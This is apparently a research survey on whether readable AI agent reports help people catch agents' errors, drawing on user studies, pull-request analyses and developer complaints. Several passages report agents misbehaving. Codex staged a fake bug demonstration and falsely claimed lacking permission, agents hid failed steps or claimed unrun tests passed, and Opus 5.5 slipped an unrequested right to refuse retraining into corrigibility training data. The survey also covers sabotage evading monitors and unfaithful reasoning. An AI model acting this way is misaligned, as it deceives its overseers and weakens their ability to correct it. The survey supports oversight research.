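| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, but only because people accepted two more right answers. People accepted 46 per cent of the wrong answers in both conditions.

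With the ordinary record, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a reviewer could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the checklist, people were about equally sure in both cases. The researchers suspect that incorrect green ticks contributed to this.

Twelve people are enough to reveal some ways reviewers go wrong, but too few to measure a moderate change in how often they do. If every judgement is treated as independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference in false acceptance is about 28 percentage points either way, so the checklist might cut false acceptance by more than half or increase it substantially. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 46 to 36 per cent, people would have to judge about 375 wrong answers with each interface instead of 24. The time saved is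 also uncertain. Of the main comparisons, only the rise in confidence when people accepted wrong answers had a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero, and it barely did.

The study tested whether people catch more errors when the evidence is easier to find. It changed structure and added information, but it didn't compare clear prose with muddled prose or an early answer with a late one. The maze experiments suggested that making evidence easier to find would help, but in those experiments the highlighted path visibly crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In web research, the agent may be wrong because of a page it never opened, and a highlight can't mark that. Several participants worried that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Many also redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces that would appear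 when people make less effort.

### Reopening the pages an agent used

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), a similar study, had similar results. It examined 96 web tasks and found that agents took about 12 steps per task, of which only three mattered for checking the answer. The paper's system, also called HANSEL, picks out the important pages and reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the evidence highlighted. If an agent has searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

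Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary view that showed the answer and source links. Both included the full step-by-step record. Participants had to submit the correct answer, not just spot errors.

On tasks they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their confidence across all tasks was 6.0 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without it. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants accepted the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were correct.

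Across the HANSEL and checklist studies, people dealt correctly with 32 of 52 wrong answers when they had the improved display and 30 of 52 when they didn't. The two studies used slightly different measures, but both give better evidence of faster review than of safer review. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), which also emphasizes speed, tested a tool that helps programmers check automatically generated bug fixes by comparing how the program runs. According to the paper's title, the tool saves a third of debugging time.

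### Planted errors in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work, so they knew what each reviewer had to find. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write six short functions with the agent's help. Two functions were correct, two had faults that made the automatic checks fail, and two had faults that passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

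Of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result, participants fixed 28 and handed over work that still contained the other 43. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases they missed.

One function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the bug, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers tracked how far each participant got towards such a test.

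| Where the review failed | Faults not fixed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which cover 34 of the 43 faults, people never produced the evidence they needed. A report could help by listing the requirements that the checks did not cover. The engineer with the Rust translation would learn more from "no test covers refunds" than from a more polished account of the tests that passed. But the agent can write that sentence only if it has identified what it left untested. In the five cases where people misread the evidence, a clearer explanation of the result might have been enough.

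People also improved with feedback. After seeing the results for their first three functions, they fixed 51 per cent of the silent faults in the second round, compared with 28 per cent in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better and interpreted the results more accurately. But their alertness may fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The latter group had only six people.

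Knowledge also mattered. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent faults, while the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that novices using a coding agent submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well. So a novice may understand every sentence of a clear report but not know which test to run.

Even an explicit warning doesn't always change a reviewer's decision. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Warnings from a monitoring system may well have helped, but 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code after being warned, and people explained that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

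### Descriptions of code changes

Outside the laboratory, programmers usually propose a change to a shared project through a pull request, which combines the new code with a written description. The description serves much the same purpose as an agent's final report, and thousands of agent-written descriptions are public.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. It found that pull requests with more structured descriptions, using headings and lists, tended to get faster responses and decisions. OpenAI's Codex used the most structure. Projects merged 83 per cent of its pull requests, and the median time to a decision was about a minute. For GitHub Copilot, the figures were 43 per cent and 13 hours.

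This is weak evidence that better descriptions help reviewers. The five agents differed in much more than their writing, and Codex also made smaller changes. Cursor, whose descriptions were mostly plain text, came second on both measures. Many people seem to have merged Codex's work with hardly any review, since the median time was one minute. A merged change can still contain errors. Watanabe and colleagues rule out causal conclusions.

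Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked at whether agents' descriptions of their pull requests matched the code. Of 23,247 pull requests, 406 had a serious mismatch, most often because the description claimed a change that the agent had not made. Projects accepted 28 per cent of these, against 80 per cent of the others, and those they accepted took 3.5 times as long to merge. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches. But agents that describe their work badly may also write worse code, which reviewers would reject whatever the description said.

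Agents leave most of their actions out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Reports were almost equally sparse whether or not developers later changed the agent's code, so a reader can't treat a sparse report as a sign of a problem.

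Leaving actions out of a report is often harmless, since most of the steps in the HANSEL tasks were irrelevant to the answer. A more serious problem is an agent claiming a result without taking the step that would establish it. In one session, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review software could mark such claims automatically, which would help even readers who trust the prose.

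In popular projects, agents alone reviewed 59 per cent of the agents' pull requests that had a recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). People alone reviewed 10 per cent, and both reviewed the rest. People may also have read some without commenting. When people review AI-generated code, they exchange 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments than on human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). They may be taking greater care, or the code may need more correction.

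Extra material in a review can also take up the time that better writing saves. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomized trials in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their comments. Reviews took longer, apparently because reviewers felt obliged to check the fixes. The slowdown disappeared when reviewers had to click to see the fixes. The researchers treated longer reviews as a harm, but some of the extra time may have gone into catching errors.

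### Supervising several agents at once

Developers increasingly run several agents in parallel, which leaves them less attention for each report. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help with this, using a planning page, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers completed short coding jobs with and without it.

With ParallelPilot, participants finished an average of 5.7 of six jobs, compared with 4.2 without it, and completed 63 per cent more jobs per minute. They also ran more agents at once, with an average peak of 3.3 instead of 2.3. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that needed it.

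After using the tool, developers said they would be comfortable supervising four agents, compared with 2.6 after working without it. In the formula for harm, N would go up with no evidence that f had gone down. The study was small and measured control by asking people how they felt, so it can't show whether more faulty work got through, but it supports the concern that people will delegate more when agents become easier to follow.

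*Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a short talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, proposes testing supervision more directly by varying the task, the number of agents and their speed, and measuring how well people keep up. Planting errors would make such a test more useful, because researchers could then count what people missed as well as how much they finished.

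Interviews suggest that developers are already selective about where they direct their attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners benefited from seeing an agent's reasoning only when they could keep up with it and make sense of it. One practitioner felt that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also began overseeing the agent before it started work, by revising the plan with it and configuring it to avoid particular mistakes.

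## What users and developers report about released models

In June 2026, users of Anthropic's models complained that the models' reports were unreadable because the text was too compressed. In August, they complained that the reports were unreadable because there was too much text. These accounts come from real work, which the experiments only imitate, but nobody planted errors in that work or counted the errors that users missed.

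### Private shorthand after long sessions

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, could work on one task for hours or days, and users noticed that its writing grew stranger as it went on. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu gave two examples from coding tasks. The model wrote "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang", which probably means that a change made earlier that day to a lighter version of some scan stopped the scan from freezing. It also called something "a latent-drift API-shape wrinkle", which may mean that two programs' versions of a shared data format could slowly diverge, though this had not yet caused an error. Besiroglu thought that the model invented codenames while reasoning and then used them as if everyone knew them. A pseudonymous commentator known as roon described a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

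Another user shared a report that Fable 5 had written after a nine-hour task. The user wrote that the report all made sense in the end but took far too much effort to parse, "like reading Shakespearian English". An engineer with ten minutes to check the report would spend most of that time working out what it meant.

Readers can also misunderstand such phrases. A different coding agent wrote of a "3-submission backtest budget" (a backtest tries out a method on past data). One reader guessed that it limited the number of backtests, counted over the three most recent submissions, but it could equally mean that the agent may submit three entries in total. A reviewer would look for different numbers in the log depending on the reading. The developer who received the phrase had been working with the agent and still had to ask what it meant.

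Users call this dialect "Claudish". slhck.info (2026), a personal blog, tentatively credits the word to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. The blog also applies it to stock phrases such as "Honest caveat" and "here's the smoking gun". These phrases are irritating but easy to understand, so they hinder a reviewer less than private shorthand does. "Honest caveat" could help a hurried reader find a limitation, unless the model also attaches it to trivial ones.

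Anthropic acknowledged the shorthand in its guide for developers who use Fable 5. The company wrote that after many tool calls, the model may string steps together with arrows, go deep into technical detail and refer to thinking that the user never saw. It suggests that developers add an instruction that allows shorthand between tool calls but calls for a final summary written for someone who saw none of the work. The summary should use complete sentences, explain each file name or other identifier in plain words, and leave out any labels the model made up. The model should choose clarity over brevity if it can't have both.

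Anthropic also tells developers that the model should keep a report short by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, not by compressing the sentences. This works only if the model judges correctly which details matter. The user may not be able to recover an omitted detail from the model's thinking, because asking Fable 5 to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal.

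### Opus 5 and the complaints about length

Anthropic had already described Claude Opus 4.7 as "quite verbose" in an engineering post on its coding agent, Claude Code, and explained that the verbosity made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. The company changed Claude Code's standing instructions to shorten the output. If the extra text helps a model think, cutting it could make the work worse, unless the model can think somewhere other than in the report.

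When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, its announcement included 24 statements from customers who had tried the model early. Two praised its clarity. One customer found its responses on open-ended analysis clearer and more concise. The other, who had used it for large changes to a research assistant's code, said it explained its reasoning "more clearly than any model we've used". Another customer was impressed that the model held its ground against a flawed design, and said such judgement "lets us trust it with less oversight".

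Other users soon disagreed about the writing. *Claude Opus 5 Is Verbose by Design* (2026), a guide published in early August by the software agency Noqta, reports that complaints flooded developer forums within days of the release. By 20 August, The Daily Claude (2026), an unofficial newsletter that summarizes popular posts on two Reddit forums, had found three threads about the problem in 24 hours. Experienced developers said they skipped Opus 5's responses because of the filler and self-correction. One with a decade of experience said the sentences barely parsed. Another tried new output settings and two kinds of written instructions, then paused all their side projects rather than keep reading.

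A week later, a post complaining that Opus 5 explained simple things at the length of a doctoral thesis drew 903 upvotes and 246 comments in nine hours, according to The Daily Claude. Commenters gave examples such as an excited preamble before a single command and a twenty-line code comment that made a one-line point. Several had gone back to Opus 4.6.

The developer with a decade of experience added that Fable didn't have this problem, although other people had been struggling with Fable's shorthand since June. They may all be right about their own sessions, since how easy a text is to read can depend on the reader and the task.

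Some users tried to make the output clearer themselves. In *Focus is the Main Feature*, a developer who had drifted towards Anthropic's models because they got to the point quickly found Opus 5 "extremely chatty" and ran its output through an AI model to make sense of it. That saves reading time, but the summarizing model may drop an important caveat. Another subscriber asked for Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English devised for aircraft manuals. This helped a little, but the subscriber then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

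Anthropic responded in August with a "Concise" setting for Claude Code, which puts results first and drops the preamble. The company promised that the work would be just as thorough. Several commenters on Reddit doubted that such a setting would solve the problem.

### Models that testers found clearer

The next release, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September. Parrott and Shipper (2026) reviewed it in *Vibe Check* for the media company Every after about a week of testing. They had found Fable 5 hard to understand and had not enjoyed talking to Opus 5. Dan Shipper's first message to colleagues about Fable 5.1 was "I can actually understand what it's saying."

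The review also includes a measurement. Fable 5.1's text came out at a lower school grade level than text from Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grade-level formulas typically count the length of words and sentences, and that makes them a poor guide to whether a reader can follow a report. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

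"The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang" has 8 words and 10 syllables, if "slim-scan" counts as one word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.12 + 14.75 − 15.59, or about 2.3, which would suit a child of seven or eight.

Parrott and Shipper found that Fable 5.1 still did more than they asked. It wrote 1,288 words when they wanted 1,000, and pulled 43 quotations when they wanted eight to 12. Five of 27 quotations were not in the source, which the reviewers could learn only by checking them against it, because an invented quotation reads as smoothly as a real one. Yet they also recommended giving the model a job such as a slide deck and doing other things in the meantime, confident of a great result in an hour or two.

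The developers' guides from the same months are less positive than the reviews. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still lists "Prose runs long and dense" among the behaviours that developers may need to correct. It also reports, as a new difficulty, that the model gives fewer updates during long tasks and that its last message may cover only the final step. Anthropic suggests asking for a closing recap that makes sense to someone who reads nothing else, since a clearly written final message could otherwise leave out most of the work.

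Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Oberoi quotes a software engineer at the finance company Ramp, who called verbose, hard-to-follow output "my biggest frustration with frontier models" and said that Opus 5.5 fixed it. A principal engineer at the Chicago Trading Company found its writing more coherent than Opus 5's. Osmani describes the model as working for longer on its own and telling users plainly what it did. The plainer writing makes its work easier to review, but the longer runs make review harder because each page covers more work.

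Testers said much the same about Fable 5.2 in November, but Anthropic's guide to the model includes a section called "Make reports easy to follow" for developers whose users read reports after long tasks. Anthropic evidently expects some of these developers to need it. Developers who want shorter reports also have to ask for them explicitly, because lowering the setting for how hard Fable 5.2 works barely changes the length of its replies.

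### Why a capable model might write unreadable reports

People who work with these models have proposed several causes. All are hypotheses, and users' stories can't settle which is right.

One hypothesis is that agents leave phrases like "the slim-scan fix" unexplained because the graders used in training have read the whole transcript. These graders can already interpret the phrase, so they don't lower the agent's score when it goes unexplained. A developer could test this by having one grader judge clarity from only the original request and the final report, while another checks the report against the transcript.

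A second possibility is that agents mostly practise writing for other models and for later versions of themselves, which may cope well with dense text that exhausts a person. The user with the nine-hour task suspected that Fable's agents picked up one another's phrases and made the dialect stronger. If so, teams of agents should produce more shorthand than a single agent in a session of the same length. One critic thinks Claude similarly writes code comments as a memory for itself, whereas programmers write them for colleagues.

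The model may also lack information about how closely the user has been following. One person asked a model to correct an error in a shared document, and the model wrote that the result was "10, not 5" because the earlier calculation had double-counted something. Nobody else who read the document had seen the 5. This person had the problem with both Fable and GPT-5.5. It can occur when a reader has missed just one exchange, even without a nine-hour session.

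Anthropic's advice on Fable 5.1 partly supports this explanation. The company recommends telling the model when an application hides tool call results, because otherwise the model may run commands to "show" users something that never appears on their screens. Anthropic also reports that its suggested instruction for Fable 5 reduces the unreadable text. That instruction mostly tells the model what the reader has not seen, but it also bans arrows and invented labels, so it is unclear which part worked.

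These explanations fit the shorthand better than the padding. A former Anthropic subscriber blamed the padding on training that focused heavily on coding ability without measuring the writing. Noqta argues instead that Opus 5 narrates and double-checks by default because Anthropic built it for long, complex jobs, and that instructions written for older models make the habit worse. The two problems may also be connected, since a developer who is tired of long reports and demands short ones could get compressed sentences again. That would explain why Anthropic is careful to distinguish leaving material out from compressing it.

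### What the complaints and the praise can show

The complaints are good evidence that unreadable reports make some people skim or stop reading. Several developers independently admitted to doing this, even though it reflects badly on them because they were meant to check the tool's work. The Daily Claude reasonably concludes that someone who skims an agent's output is approving it without reviewing it.

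The newsletter is poor evidence of how many people do this, because it picks the most popular posts. That favours loud complaints, and an upvote may only mean that someone enjoyed a rant. The danger comes from people who stop reading the reports but keep merging the code, and not everyone who gives up on a report does that. The developer who paused the side projects let no faulty code through while they were paused. Others asked the model to explain itself again, which took time but gave them another chance to notice an error.

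Clearer writing would not get everyone who has stopped checking a model's work to start again. One developer who had used Claude Code daily for more than six months could no longer remember which outside service their project called or what its database tables were for, and admitted to skimming the model's questions. One commenter replied, "Welcome to management," and another called it review fatigue. The developer had handed over so much work that they no longer knew the project well enough to judge it, and a well-written report on the latest change would do little to fix that.

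The testimonials are weak evidence that clearer reports help reviewers catch more errors. Anthropic chose which ones to publish, and they describe the impressions of people trying out a new product. Customers praised Opus 5's clarity in July, a few weeks before other users called it unreadable. Both groups may have been sincere, because one of the two clarity statements concerned open-ended analysis while the complaints came mainly from programmers. But the July praise would have badly misled anyone using it to predict programmers' reactions, and the September praise is the same kind of evidence. Parrott and Shipper are more credible on readability because they had criticized the earlier models, but they didn't test whether they missed fewer errors.

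The grade-level comparison is the only measurement of the writing in these accounts, and it does not measure the writing's effect on readers. Developers' safety tests often measure how the model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, reports agentic safety tests of whether the model refuses malicious requests and resists instructions planted by an attacker. Testers praised Opus 5.5 for its clarity, but without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

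### What reviewers need besides a readable report

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue that companies rely on users to catch agents' failures without giving them the means to do it. Their primer, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They hold that people can step in effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see enough of what it did, and can control it. They also want organizations that use agents to give reviewers time, training, and the authority to stop a job or have the agent run it again.

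In one case from the laboratory, an agent produced a result that the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Researchers had asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data for all the others. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check despite the error.

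The researchers found the shortcut by going back through what the agent had done. Putting the outcome first would not have exposed the mistake, because the outcome looked fine. If the agent had written "I used one fly to represent the group", any biologist would have seen the mistake at once.

Checking agents' work by reading their logs is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They argue that asking the agents to explain themselves afterwards can't replace reading the log, because the explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend letting users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it. The experiments with linked evidence suggest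 this would speed up checking, but they didn't show that people accept fewer wrong answers.

A specialist can sometimes check an agent's work without reading much. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it requires knowing how flies walk, and it can miss errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame and leave the plot looking normal.

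Passi and Singh describe individual cases, mostly from one laboratory, so they can't say how often agents make such mistakes or how much their recommendations would help. Their point about authority needs less evidence. The engineer with the Rust translation might read a clear report, rerun the date tests and find that the new program would send out wrong invoices. If the managers have already promised the release for that morning and the engineer can't delay it, customers will still get those invoices.

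## Clear reports that were false or incomplete

An agent can support a false report with convincing evidence. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex which commit (a saved change to a program) had introduced a bug in the program's user interface. The answer had to be a commit from the range of dates Luu gave.

The usual method is bisection. A programmer tests the version in the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the fault, and repeats, so searching a thousand commits takes only about ten rounds. But this code had no tests, and Git's tool for automatic bisection wouldn't work on it.

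Codex first named a commit from after the range, which couldn't be right. It made one or two more obviously wrong guesses before settling on a plausible commit. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove this theory, Codex said it had written a test that confirmed the theory. Luu then asked for a video recorded in the normal browser test environment, with all the software running. Codex falsely said it didn't have permission for that and offered a video made with Playwright, a browser automation tool. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it.

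Luu found the video convincing but felt something was off, so tried to reproduce the bug by hand in the versions before and after the commit. It turned out that Codex had fabricated the whole demonstration by building an artificial browser environment that produced a fake version of the bug.

A careful reader would have had some warning signs. The dates alone showed that the first answer was wrong, and the wrong guesses that followed were a reason to doubt the next one. Codex had also written the test that confirmed its own theory, and had recorded the video in a different environment from the one Luu asked for. But an honest agent might also guess badly, or lack a permission and offer a substitute. None of these signs showed that the final commit was the wrong one, and Luu had to run the real program to find that out.

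The check took little work compared with the original job. If a commit causes a bug, the version before it works and the version after it is broken, so Luu needed to try only those two versions. Better prose would not have made this check easier, and it might have made the false report more persuasive. This is one person's account of a model from 2025, probably GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so it can't show how often agents stage evidence.

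### Errors that build up in documents

Luu knew what the bug looked like, but someone who hands an agent a long document to edit may not know where a mistake could be. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much models damage documents in such work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

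Each test asks a model to make a change and then undo it. In one, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so the researchers can score the result without paying an expert to write a reference answer. They used a different scoring program for each field. The one for recipes deducts marks if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg.

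The researchers chained ten of these round trips together, for a total of 20 edits. The table gives the average score for four of the 19 models, and a score of 100 means the document came back intact. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
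|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost an average of about 25 per cent. Severe failures caused roughly 80 per cent of the damage across the benchmark, while other round trips left the document almost unchanged, so a reviewer who checked only one could easily have picked a good one. Early scores also did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

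Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly altered it. A missing page is fairly easy to notice, but a recipe that wrongly lists 800 g of butter reads as smoothly as one with the correct 200 g. Each edit began in a new session, so a model given the altered recipe had no record of the right amount.

DELEGATE-52 tests the work product, and the models did not write final reports for a reviewer. But it shows why a clear report might not help, since "I merged the expense files into one ledger, in date order" could be true even if the model had changed some of the amounts. An AI reviewer may not be a reliable substitute for DELEGATE-52's specialized scoring. Laban and colleagues tried general-purpose measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and these explained at most a quarter of the variation in the specialized scores.

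Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, so the figures do not estimate the damage in ordinary office work. It also points out that commercial systems can reduce such errors with repeated checks and specialized tools. But when the researchers gave four GPT models basic tools to read and write files and run code, the models lost an average of six more points. In Python programming, however, strong models lost less than 1 per cent. Newer models probably do better in other fields too, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

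### Failures that agents did not mention

In DELEGATE-52, a model may not have known that it had altered anything. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes agents that left out problems they could identify as soon as someone asked. In one case, Claude ran an existing script to set up several new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but Claude reported only that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure by trying to use the computers.

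In a larger job, an agent's report misled without saying anything false. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting for slow operations, and to make it interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It also added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which was accurate and sounded like a sensible design decision. The existing tests passed because they were still testing the old code.

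Reports can also mention a failure in a way that is easy to miss. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes listed unfinished work under "limitations" without making clear that they had skipped part of the task. They almost never volunteered that they might have done a job badly. One agent built a set of questions that were meant to require several steps of reasoning but gave away the answer to one of them. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent displayed a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the flaw. It identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

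Greenblatt mostly used Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, often with nobody watching, and expects these problems to be less common in closely supervised programming. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, but Greenblatt saw it cheat more, perhaps because the tasks had changed by then.

A more recent case involves Opus 5.5, the model that testers praised for its plain writing. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using it to prepare documents for training a model to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people correct and retrain it. Lundqvist had asked for documents that made this attitude believable even in extreme cases. Without saying so, Opus 5.5 added an exception that allowed a model to refuse to carry out a change to itself that it found abhorrent. In the tests that followed, the trained model's rate of consent to objectionable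 retraining stayed at zero.

The exception made that result impossible to interpret, because the documents had partly taught the model to refuse. When pressed, Opus 5.5 acknowledged that nobody had asked it to add the exception. Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse on tasks it doesn't like, but one anecdote isn't enough to distinguish that from an ordinary drafting mistake.

### Why omissions are hardest to catch

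A reader can test a false statement but may not notice an omission. If an agent wrongly writes that the setup script succeeded, the engineer can rerun it. But if the agent writes only "the new machines are ready for your team", the engineer may not know there was a script.

An agent that writes answer-first also chooses what to leave out. If it leaves out something essential, the report reads just as well, so readers can't tell from the prose that anything is missing. Agents leave most of their actions out of their reports, so a missing detail isn't suspicious in itself. A long, untidy report may be safer in this respect. If an agent had pasted in everything the setup script printed, a reader could have found the errors.

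A company could require every report to answer "Which commands failed?" and "Which parts of the request did you not complete?" An agent that would otherwise leave out a failed script would then have to mention it or give a false answer that someone could check. Software could answer the first question without the agent, because programs normally return a code that indicates whether they succeeded.

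The agent may still give a false answer. Greenblatt wouldn't let an agent stop until it declared that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist, and it sometimes declared this falsely. Open-ended questions can instead lead an agent to assume there is a problem when there isn't. When one agent was asked to look for issues in work that had none, it took the request as a hint and repeatedly asked Greenblatt where the issue was.

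### Checking claims against tool results

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends a separate instruction to prevent false progress reports. It tells the model to check each claim against a tool result from the same session before reporting progress. The model should report only work it can point to evidence for, identify anything it hasn't verified, and mention failed tests and skipped steps. In Anthropic's tests, this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic doesn't give the rates with and without the instruction.

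The guide's instruction to write readable summaries is in a different part from its instruction to report truthfully. A developer who used only the readability instruction could get a well-written account of tests that the agent never ran.

The two instructions could also conflict, because an agent trying to keep its summary short has a reason to leave out a skipped step that the other instruction requires it to mention. A developer who uses both should probably specify that summaries must always include failed and skipped steps.

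Checking claims against tool results would probably not have exposed Codex's staged video. Codex could have cited a real result for "the test passes before this commit and fails after it", because the test behaved that way in the artificial environment. An independent reviewer is more likely to ask whether the environment was the right one. Anthropic's guide notes that separate agents that start without the first agent's history tend to do better than an agent criticizing its own work.

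Some of Anthropic's published tests measure honest reporting directly. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that went through the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement in honesty, which is separate from readability. If the same rate applied to a company's everyday work, 200 sessions would produce about nine dishonest summaries. The actual rate could be much lower or higher, since a test may use situations that tempt a model to misreport.

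For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are useful here because the only honest report is that the agent failed. Greenblatt notes that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. Anthropic concedes that its wider testing "still has limits". Opus 5.5's record score on the overall behavioural audit is encouraging, but a customer can't tell from it what share of final reports leave out something important.

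### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A report may also describe the result correctly but misstate how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies in what models write. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a tidy argument each time. Someone who read only one of the arguments might see nothing wrong with it. In this research, models that think before replying were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

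In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning traces. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in the reasoning trace. Across six kinds of hint, it appeared in an average of 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

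These figures come from early-2025 models answering questions that needed little written reasoning. When a model needs to write out a long calculation, it can leave out less of how it reached the answer. Later research also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the reasoning to detect a problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that models can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because their reasoning, like some final reports, omits key factors. The size of this problem varies sharply between model families.

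The same review cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines differences between what open models write while thinking and what they put in their answers. If the final report is less faithful than the thinking, a reviewer who sees only the report has less reliable evidence than a monitoring program that can read the thinking. In one test described in Digital Applied's summary, a monitor that read Fable 5's reasoning caught all of its sabotage, but 9.2 per cent went undetected when the model stopped narrating.

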